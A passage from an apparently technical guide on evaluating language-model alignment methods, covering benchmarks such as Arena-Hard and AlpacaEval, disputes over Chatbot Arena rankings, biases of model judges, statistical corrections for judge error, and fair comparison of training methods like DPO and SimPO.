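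Arena-Hard was designed to tell strong models apart. The original version's prompts cover 250 topic clusters, mostly technical problems, and its baseline is a GPT-4 model from March 2023. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Arena-Hard v2.0 in their 2026 experiments. A high score on either version is weak evidence of how well a model handles casual conversation.

In MT-Bench, the model has to answer a follow-up question in each conversation. The benchmark has only ten conversations in each of its eight categories, which include writing, mathematics and role play, so it can reveal a serious weakness but not a small improvement.

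WildBench is the closest of the four to ordinary use, because its tasks come from people who wanted an answer. The judge receives a checklist for each task. Comparing against three baselines also reduces the risk that the result depends on one badly chosen model. However, the baselines date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading models are much stronger.

### Why scores from different papers disagree

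Yang and colleagues propose MetaAPO, a training method that uses a small network to select which prompts need new answers from the policy. They state that they depart from the official MT-Bench setting by following recent papers in using GPT-4o as judge and baseline. They also replace the official baseline for AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o. The judge is "GPT-4o-latest", a name that does not identify a fixed version, so another group might not be able to repeat the test. For Arena-Hard, they give the baseline as a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 in the main text, but as the GPT-4 model from March 2023 in the appendix. Readers therefore can't tell which model MetaAPO beat on 43.9% of prompts when it started from Llama 3.1 8B.

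Such changes can matter more than the choice of training method. Sun and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both applied SimPO to Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues' model had a lower win rate than Yang and colleagues' on AlpacaEval 2 (28.2% to 40.0%) but a higher one on Arena-Hard (59.0% to 54.6%). With DPO, their MT-Bench grades were 9.0 and 7.8, a gap about nine times as large as that between DPO and the best of the 11 methods Sun and colleagues compared. The two groups used different judges and different fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, so we can't tell from the scores whose training worked better. Comparisons within Yang and colleagues' paper are sounder because the same judge scored every method. MetaAPO had the highest win rates there on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for both starting models, but DPO scored higher than MetaAPO on MT-Bench for Qwen2.5 (7.83 to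 7.78).

Scores also rise when the training data resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, the voting site that supplied Arena-Hard's prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, the model did slightly worse on outside benchmarks. The gain therefore came from familiarity with one kind of prompt and answer, and deleting exact copies of the test prompts from the training data would not remove it.

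Training and evaluation can also overlap in less obvious ways. One of AlpacaEval's five sources is Anthropic's helpfulness test set, so training on HH-RLHF exposes a model to similar requests. A model trained on UltraFeedback learns from GPT-4's choices, and if a GPT-4 model is also the judge, part of the trained model's win rate may come from preferences it shares with the judge.

A saturated test is less able to distinguish between strong models. LLM Stats' *Arena Hard*, a page that collects scores for 26 models, lists Qwen3 235B first with 95.6%. If that score comes from the original 500 prompts, the model lost on only 22, which are the only ones where a better model could improve. A newer baseline leaves more room for improvement, but the old scores then can't be compared with the new ones.

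### Live voting on Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site has no fixed prompts or baseline. It converts the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings on the Elo scale, so a model's rating accounts for the strength of its opponents. The operator, formerly LMArena, renamed itself Arena in 2026. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

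The top models in the Arena ranking have similar scores. In the ranking for 5–11 October 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon leads with 1525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 1507, and the tenth model has 1494. On the Elo scale, the leader would win about 53% of direct comparisons with the second model and 54% with the tenth. The leader's score has a margin of error of 9 points after 4,892 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6's score still has a margin of 3 points after 79,415 votes.

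Live voting suits claims about what a broad public likes at first sight, and fresh prompts make it hard to memorise the test. However, the voters are self-selected, and averaging over all of them can hide differences between individual users' rankings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. This is an interpretation rather than an experimental result, but a vote between two answers can't show whether the advice in them worked.

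### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena. Arena's operator, LMArena, also has commercial interests. In a press release, LMArena (2026) stated that it sells evaluation services to AI developers and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

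Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing, which they argue inflates scores. Arena let some developers test many variants of a model and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The Decoder reports a gain of around 100 points from ten nearly identical variants. Arena replied that the large gains come from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said new votes reduce it to zero.

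The reply quotes Arena's margins of error as roughly 18 to 27 points for two entries of one model. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good variants would on average score 14 to 21 points too high. A gain of 100 points would therefore require real differences between the variants.

New votes correct for luck, but the public may still get a different model from the one voters liked. Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick, and the ordinary version scored much lower. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

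Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They counted another 8.9% for fully open-source models, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%. Arena replied that the total was 40.9% and accused the critics of leaving out models such as Llama. These totals are close, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether Arena should show the strongest models more often. Arena does this to improve the experience for users, but it also gives those models' developers more data.

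The critics rely on the Arena-Hard experiment to show the effect of that data. In it, the win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena rightly points out that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and no human votes, so the result can't be read as a gain on the live leaderboard. But it is still a direct warning to researchers who test alignment methods on Arena-Hard that such data can raise win rates on that benchmark.

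Models also disappear from the voting. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared without notice, although the official list had only 47. Bradley-Terry assumes that one fixed rating explains a model's results, which becomes doubtful if the model leaves before voters' prompts and the competing models change. Arena promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena publish every private score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

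### How well automatic tests predict votes

Human votes are expensive, so it is useful to know whether a cheaper test can stand in for them. The most direct check comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test built from two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The second is 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, where a program can mark each answer as right or wrong.

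Frick and colleagues then tested whether scores on this data predicted the results of training. They used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and used each of nine reward models to select a set of preference pairs from these answers. They trained one copy of Llama on each set with DPO, then put all nine on Arena for six days with three unmodified models and collected 12,190 votes.

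The best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, while the starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored no higher than the starting model, although these four gaps are within the margins of error. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies, as the one with 340 billion parameters came last and one with 7 billion came third.

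Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the final Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures may have inflated the correlation. The experiment also covers only one starting model and one training method, DPO.

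Ranking models is much easier than predicting individual votes. In Frick and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judge instructions agreed with 67.7% of individual votes, excluding ties, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Errors on individual votes average out when the models differ widely. However, a reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 models had almost no correlation with its usefulness in training. A high rank correlation on a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a test can detect a small gain from a new alignment method.

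The same caution applies to AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. A new model answers prompts from the site, and a reward model trained on users' votes compares these answers with those of other models. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with live scores for models released after the reward model's training data ended, at the end of April 2026. The test is fair because the training data did not include these models, but the figure is Arena's own and covers models from many developers rather than close variants of one model.

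Gutierrez and colleagues tried to predict preferences from ordinary benchmarks, whose questions have correct answers. They used results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. Instead of counting each question equally, they learned a weight for each one:

model's score = sum over questions of (weight × result on the question)

Training uses the same loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model to choose weights that rank the preferred model in each pair higher. The weights were learned from smaller models and tested on models above a size cutoff. For models with more than 30 billion parameters, the rank correlation with one measure of helpfulness rose from 0.33 to 0.71. With a different reward model as the measure, it rose from 0.05 to only 0.39.

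These "preferences" are scores from reward models, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights predict human votes. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues could identify the right twenty only after seeing the results. The low correlations before weighting are more useful for choosing tests, because they mean that a good average score on knowledge and mathematics is weak evidence that people will like a model's answers.

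### Choosing tests for a stated claim

1. Write the claim out in full, including who should prefer the answers, to which requests, and over which opponent. "Better aligned" is too vague to test.
2. Choose prompts that match those requests. WildBench suits everyday use, Arena-Hard suits difficult technical questions, and held-out TL;DR posts suit summarisation. Add a second test with a different source of prompts if the claim is general.
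3. Compare the test's sources with the training data. Remove copies and close paraphrases, and replace the test if both come from the same site or if the judge also labelled the training pairs.
4. Run every model again with the same dated version of the judge, and compare the new method's model directly with its rival. Do not copy scores from other papers.
5. Try a small sample first. If one side wins nearly every comparison, choose harder prompts or a closer opponent. Then calculate how many prompts the test needs to detect the claimed win rate.
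6. If the claim is about people, collect human votes on at least some of the same answers. With 190 votes, about as many as Frick and colleagues collected for each pair of models, the margin of error is 7 points. If only a model has judged the answers, name that model in the claim.

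## Using a model as judge and checking its verdicts

Using a model as judge costs far less than using people. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models and reported that a comparison cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, even when each judge saw the answers in both orders. At those prices, the 805 comparisons in AlpacaEval would cost about $0.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $12 with Claude Sonnet 4.

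Model judges also make tests easier to repeat, because another group can run the same judge on new answers but can't recruit the same people in the same frame of mind. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, describes AlpacaEval's judge as fast, cheap, replicable and validated against 20,000 human annotations.

Soumik's best combination of judge and prompt agreed with human labels on 71% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, when chance would produce about 36%. This measure is strict, because a tie counts as correct only if the human label is also a tie. Errors that favour both methods equally pull the win rate towards 50% but leave the better method ahead, while errors that favour one method can put the worse one ahead.

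### The procedure

Before collecting verdicts, the evaluator writes down what makes one answer better than another. An instruction to "choose the better answer" leaves the judge to decide how to balance warmth, accuracy and brevity. For the person panicking about a presentation, the criterion might be which answer would better help them prepare, with sound advice counting for more than tone. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found that model judges agreed with people when the criteria were explicit or one answer was clearly better.

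A detailed criterion alone does not ensure that a judge agrees with people. When Soumik asked judges to score five qualities before giving a verdict, agreement with people changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 65.2%, but the other judges' by 2 points or less. The human labellers still need the written criterion too, because otherwise they and the judge may apply different criteria.

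The evaluator then removes model names and any other information about the answers' source. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it 2025 and the other answer 1950, but 42% when they swapped the labels. Labelling one answer "expert" and the other "unknown source" shifted its choices by 18 percentage points. Some of the other shifts were only 4 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the labels, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

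The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and the evaluator needs a rule for verdicts that change with the order. As with ties, the evaluator can count them as half a win for each side or discard them. Discarding them removes mostly close comparisons, which exaggerates the difference between the methods. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

Soumik recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this rule raised agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially appealing, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLMBar has no true ties, so each recorded tie counts as an error. This is a good reason not to use the rule when the aim is to pick the right answer in each pair, but it doesn't show that counting ties as half wins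 distorts an average.

People then judge a random sample of the same comparisons, using the same criterion and without seeing the model names or the judge's verdicts. If at least two people label each comparison, the evaluator also learns how often people disagree, which limits how much agreement to expect from any judge. For each method, the evaluator calculates how often the judge agrees with people on the comparisons in which they preferred that method. If the evaluator uses the labels to change the judge's prompt, the final check needs new labels.

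Finally, the evaluator fixes the judge's dated version, prompt, temperature and rule for inconsistent verdicts before seeing the competing methods' scores. Anyone who changes these afterwards can, even unintentionally, select the judge that favours the new method. The verdicts and human labels are worth keeping. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that if a provider retires the judge, the evaluator can run its replacement on the labelled sample without paying for new labels.

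### Position, length and style

Soumik measured bias with pairs of answers whose content was equally good, so an unbiased judge would declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or more heavily formatted answer minus the share for the other answer. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or more heavily formatted answer, and 0 means it had no overall preference. The last two columns show agreement with people on MT-Bench, first with a minimal prompt and then with a combination of the five-part criterion, step-by-step analysis and both answer orders.

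| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% | 71.0% |

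After correction for 20 comparisons, the gains from the combined method remained significant for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

**Position bias** is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Soumik found little position bias when judges compared two identical answers, with scores of 0.04 or less. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, instead used 500 pairs in which people had preferred one answer. They showed the preferred answer first, then second. The swap reversed 7.9% of initially correct verdicts for DeepSeek-R1, 25.4% for Kimi K2 and 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

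The two tests measure different things, since a judge that calls identical answers a tie can still be swayed by order when the answers differ and the choice is hard. Some of the reversals may also be random. The standard remedy is to show the judge both orders, and this works better with a stronger prompt. For Claude, Soumik's rule produced ties on 32.8% of pairs with the minimal prompt and 12.5% with the combined one, so more comparisons yielded a preference.

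**Length bias** varies across judges in direction and size. Each of Soumik's 50 pairs contained a base answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated more but added no new facts. Llama and both Gemini models tended to choose the longer version, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. No prompting method reduced length bias in every judge.

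People can share this bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original AlpacaEval did not control for length and style because people had shown similar biases in the data its developers analysed. Once the test became a public leaderboard, however, model developers could exploit the judge's bias, probably more than they could have exploited human biases.

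**Style bias** was the largest bias that Soumik measured. One answer in each pair used headings, lists and bold type, and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Two people judged 30 of the pairs to check whether the formatting made answers easier to read. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure at 53%. With only 60 human judgements, 57% is consistent with no preference, but the gap between people and the most biased judges is too large to attribute to chance.

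Step-by-step analysis reduced the style score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also recommends removing formatting before judging. That makes sense when a claim is about the content of answers, but if users will see the formatting, removing it means the judge evaluates something different from what they will see.

A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs of answers is a poor guide to its biases. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on 12 kinds of bias, including confident tone, invented citations and statements that most people preferred the worse answer. Two reward models had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but the added cues reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's. General-purpose models with strong reasoning were among the least affected. Zhou and colleagues also retrained judges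 on pairs in which the worse answer carried the misleading feature, and report that this reduced bias while largely preserving accuracy. For most kinds of alteration, the test itself relies on a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check that the change did not affect which answer was better.

Answers with no useful content at all have scored highly with automatic judges.

### Judges related to the models they assess

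**Self-preference bias** is a judge's preference for its own answers, or those of its model family, beyond what their quality justifies. Hiding the models' names does not remove it, and Marioriyad and colleagues cite evidence linking it to models' ability to recognise their own writing. When they labelled one answer human-written and the other machine-written, their judges favoured the one labelled human, so the answers' content and labels can push a verdict in opposite directions.

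Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs with one answer from Gemini and one from Claude, and found that they did not consistently prefer answers from their own family. He warns that independently written answers may differ in accuracy or completeness, so even a consistent preference would not prove bias. Human labels provide a baseline for comparison. If a Claude judge chooses Claude's answer on 60% of pairs and people choose it on 52%, the judge favours Claude by 8 points more than people do. Soumik also cites a finding that self-preference is not strongly correlated with a judge's capability, so using a more capable judge would not reliably reduce it. It is safer to use a judge from a family with no model in the comparison.

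**Preference leakage**, already described for UltraFeedback, occurs when a policy wins partly because it learned the judge's preferences from its training data. It can occur even when the judge wrote neither answer, for example if GPT-4o labels the training pairs for method A, people label those for method B, and GPT-4o then judges the two trained policies. It can also occur if the judge is a later version of the model that produced the data, a copy fine-tuned from it, or another member of its family. In the extreme case, the judge is the reward model used to produce the policy's answers.

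If both methods learn from the same GPT-4o labels, leakage raises both win rates against an outside baseline but distorts a direct comparison between the methods less. It can still favour the method that fits the labels more closely. An evaluator can check for leakage by giving the same answers to a judge from an unrelated model family. If GPT-4o gives method A a win rate of 60% and the unrelated judge gives it 48%, at least one of these figures is misleading, but the gap may reflect other differences between the judges as well as leakage. Human labels on a sample of the answers show which judge is closer to people's preferences.

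### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval handles length bias after the judge has given its verdicts. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts and use it to estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's:

P(judge prefers policy) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

σ is the sigmoid function, and m and b stand for the policy and the baseline. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the policy's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, L is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. In the last term, γ_x describes how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty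 affects the policy's chances.

Suppose that the policy answers the panicking speaker in 900 characters and the baseline in 600, and that s is 300.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| General advantage | θ_m − θ_b | −0.20 |
| Length | 0.8 × tanh(300 / 300) | 0.61 |
| Prompt | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 0.51 |

The regression predicts that the judge prefers the policy's answer with probability σ(0.51), or 62%. To control for length, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, which lowers the sum to −0.10 and the probability to 47.5%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

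Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. They also penalise large values of φ slightly. Otherwise a developer could cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly, and the regression would attribute the poor results to length and raise the model's score.

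One test of the length adjustment used prompts telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. Other models benefited less, with Claude 2.1's length-controlled rate still ranging from 18.2% to 30.3%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is inconclusive (p = 0.07). In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

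Some of that movement may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length influenced verdicts through information mass. Setting the length term to zero is fair if the warm answer is longer because it repeats the reassurance, but it can remove credit for advice the speaker needed if the answer is longer because it explains which points to practise. The regression uses only the number of characters, so it corrects both cases in the same way.

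It also uses one value of φ for all of a model's answers, although detail helps more with some requests than with others. If the policy's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, there are no comparisons at equal length, so the result depends on the formula being right where there is no data. The formula also does not control for formatting or tone. An evaluator could add a term for the difference in the number of headings or lists, but would then have to decide, as with length, whether each feature helps the reader.

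### How judge error can reverse a result

Suppose that a judge prefers method A's answers to method B's in 56% of comparisons. Human labels show that the judge agrees with people on 90% of the comparisons that people give to A, but on only 70% of those they give to B. This could happen if A writes longer answers and the judge likes length. Let W be the win rate that people would give A, and q_A and q_B the two agreement rates. The judge's verdicts for A come from two sources, the true wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins:

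observed win rate = q_A × W + (1 − q_B) × (1 − W)

With these numbers, 0.56 = 0.9W + 0.3(1 − W), which simplifies to 0.56 = 0.3 + 0.6W. W is therefore 0.26 / 0.6, or 43%, and people prefer method B. In 1,000 comparisons, people would give A 433 wins and B 567. The judge would recognise 390 of A's wins and wrongly give A another 170, for a total of 560. In general:

W = (observed win rate + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

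Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and uses the same two rates, 90% and 70%, as its main example. A judge with these rates overstates any true win rate below 75% and understates any above it.

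The judge in this example agrees with people on 79% of all comparisons. If it had agreed with them equally often whichever method they preferred, an observed win rate of 56% for A would have implied a true win rate of about 60%, and A would be ahead. A single agreement figure therefore can't show whether the judge's errors could have reversed the result.

### Uncertainty in the agreement rates

The two agreement rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. With 100 labelled comparisons of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 90% rate and 9 points for the 70% rate. If q_B were really 79%, the corrected win rate would be 51% instead of 43%. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the sampling error in the judge's own win rate:

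variance of W = [ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − W)² × q_B(1 − q_B)/m_B + W² × q_A(1 − q_A)/m_A ] / (q_A + q_B − 1)²

P is the observed win rate, n is the number of comparisons the judge made, and m_A and m_B are the numbers of labelled comparisons in which people preferred method A and method B. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's choices. In the example J is 0.6, and dividing by J widens the margin by two thirds. The table shows what an evaluator could expect with 805 judge verdicts and 200 human labels.

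| Estimate | Win rate for A | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 56% | ±3.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 43% | ±11.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 43% | ±6.9 points |
| Human labels and verdicts combined | 43% | ±5.8 points |

The uncorrected result has the smallest margin of error but puts the wrong method ahead. The correction removes the bias but leaves a range from 32% to 54%, so the evaluator can't tell which method people prefer. Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would reduce the corrected margin only to 9.5 points, because the rest of the error comes from the limited number of human labels.

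The 200 human labels give a more precise estimate without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge agrees with people equally often on both methods' wins, its agreement rate must be at least 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, and higher if the true win rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough.

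The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge's verdicts:

W = human win rate in the sample + λ × (judge's win rate elsewhere − judge's win rate in the sample)

If the judge gives A a higher win rate in the labelled sample than elsewhere, the sample was probably too favourable to A, so the estimate moves down. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human ones. With a poor judge, λ approaches zero and the estimate is almost the same as one based on the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable.

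Experiments on real win rates show this difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used 10% of the human labels to correct a judge and tested the result against all of them. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, enough to include almost any win rate, while those from prediction-powered inference were 35 to 44 points wide. Lee and colleagues had better results with GPT-4.1 mini and six older models from Chatbot Arena. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But these intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, still too wide to detect the gains of a few points that papers on alignment methods often report.

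### Agreement rates for new models

Measuring a judge's agreement rates once and reusing them for every later model would save most of the labelling. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction allows this, provided that the judge's chance of error depends only on which answer people prefer. The correction then stays unbiased even if the new model's true win rate differs from the old one's. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because its labelled sample must represent the comparisons being tested.

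The biases described above are a reason to doubt that a judge's agreement rate will stay the same when it evaluates a new method. If a judge favours long answers, the rate changes when the new method writes longer ones. The rate can also fall when two methods are close in quality, because those comparisons are harder to judge.

Fiedler showed the danger of correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates. The experiment used judges that marked single answers as right or wrong; the same formula applies to win rates, but the experiment did not test them. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind,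 with an interval from 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in the judge's quality is therefore weak grounds for reusing its error rates across models, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

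It is safer to collect new human labels for the comparison that the claim is about. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's agreement rates with their margins of error, along with the number of labels and the models whose outputs were labelled, and weakening the claim if the judge proves unreliable.

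## Comparing training methods on equal terms

Even with a precise win rate from a sound judge, researchers can credit the difference between two models to their training methods only if the training runs were otherwise alike. The original form of ORPO trains a base model in one stage, whereas DPO normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8% for ORPO and 23.4% for DPO. When they started ORPO from the same fine-tuned model as DPO and dropped the supervised fine-tuning term from its loss, its win rate rose to 24.1%.

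| Hold equal | What that means | What an unequal choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | the same saved weights, including any earlier fine-tuning | credit a method with training that came before it |
| Data | the same prompts, pairs and labels | make better labels look like a better loss |
| Answer source | old answers for every method, or new answers from the policy for every method | let only one method learn from its current mistakes |
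| Tuning effort | the same number of trial runs, over ranges that suit each method | pit a carefully tuned new method against a neglected old one |
| Stopping rule | the same number of passes through the data, or the same rule for choosing a saved version | give one method more chances of a lucky result |
| Decoding | the same temperature, length limit and prompt format | change the scores without any change in the models |

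Sometimes the source of the answers is part of the method. PPO, for example, always trains on new answers from the policy. Researchers can still compare the complete methods, but they also need a run that trains DPO on new answers to learn how much of the difference comes from the loss.

### Identical settings and equal tuning effort

Giving every method the same settings can be unfair, because a setting can have the same name in two methods and do different things. DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. If training raises the log probability of each of the 200 tokens in the warm answer by 0.1, then with β = 0.1, DPO's implied reward for the answer rises by 2 and SimPO's by 0.01. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on Llama 3.1 8B, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO, so a shared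 value of 0.1 would have suited none of them. Names also vary between programs, and some use "beta" for the weight of a whole loss term.

Tuning can change a score more than switching methods does. ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning, a similar method that scores each answer separately) originally had no β parameter. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. In a summarisation test with a smaller model, ASFT gained 43.4 points.

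Equal tuning effort means that each method gets the same number of trial runs over a range chosen for that method. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, came close to this. After consulting the methods' developers, they chose three hyperparameters to tune for each algorithm and usually tried three values of each, giving 27 combinations per task. For most algorithms, however, the lowest learning rate they tried worked best, so a still lower rate might have improved some of them and changed the ranking.

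Gorbatovski and colleagues used a finer search but tried more settings for some methods than for others. On Llama 3.1 8B, their main grid had 7 combinations of settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA (noise contrastive alignment). They also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same test scores they report, so methods with more combinations had more chances to score well by luck.

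Comparing methods at their default settings is still useful in practice because it shows how well each one works for someone who does not tune it. It can't show which method performs better when each is tuned as well as possible.

### Quality against KL divergence

A single score for each method also leaves out how far each policy has moved from the starting model. Changing β changes both that distance and the win rate, so a method may score higher only because its researchers let the policy move further. Suppose that two methods give these win rates against the same baseline:

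| KL divergence from the starting model | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | 58% | 55% |
| 20 | 60% | 58% |
| 40 | not run | 59% |

Someone who trained C to a KL divergence of 10 and D to 40 would report 58% for C and 59% for D and rank D higher, even though C is better at every KL divergence where both have a result.

To draw such a curve, researchers train each method with several values of β, then measure the win rate and KL divergence of each resulting policy on the same prompts. The policies that no other policy beats on both measures form the Pareto front. If one method's curve is higher along its whole length, the case for that method is strong. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how far the developer will let the policy move from the starting model, given the risks. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so answer length is worth reporting beside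 it.

Gorbatovski and colleagues drew these curves for eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO reached higher win rates than the other four, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Methods whose losses do not include the starting model, such as ORPO, did not get close to zero KL divergence even at high β, so curves may not overlap at low KL divergence.

### The OXRL study

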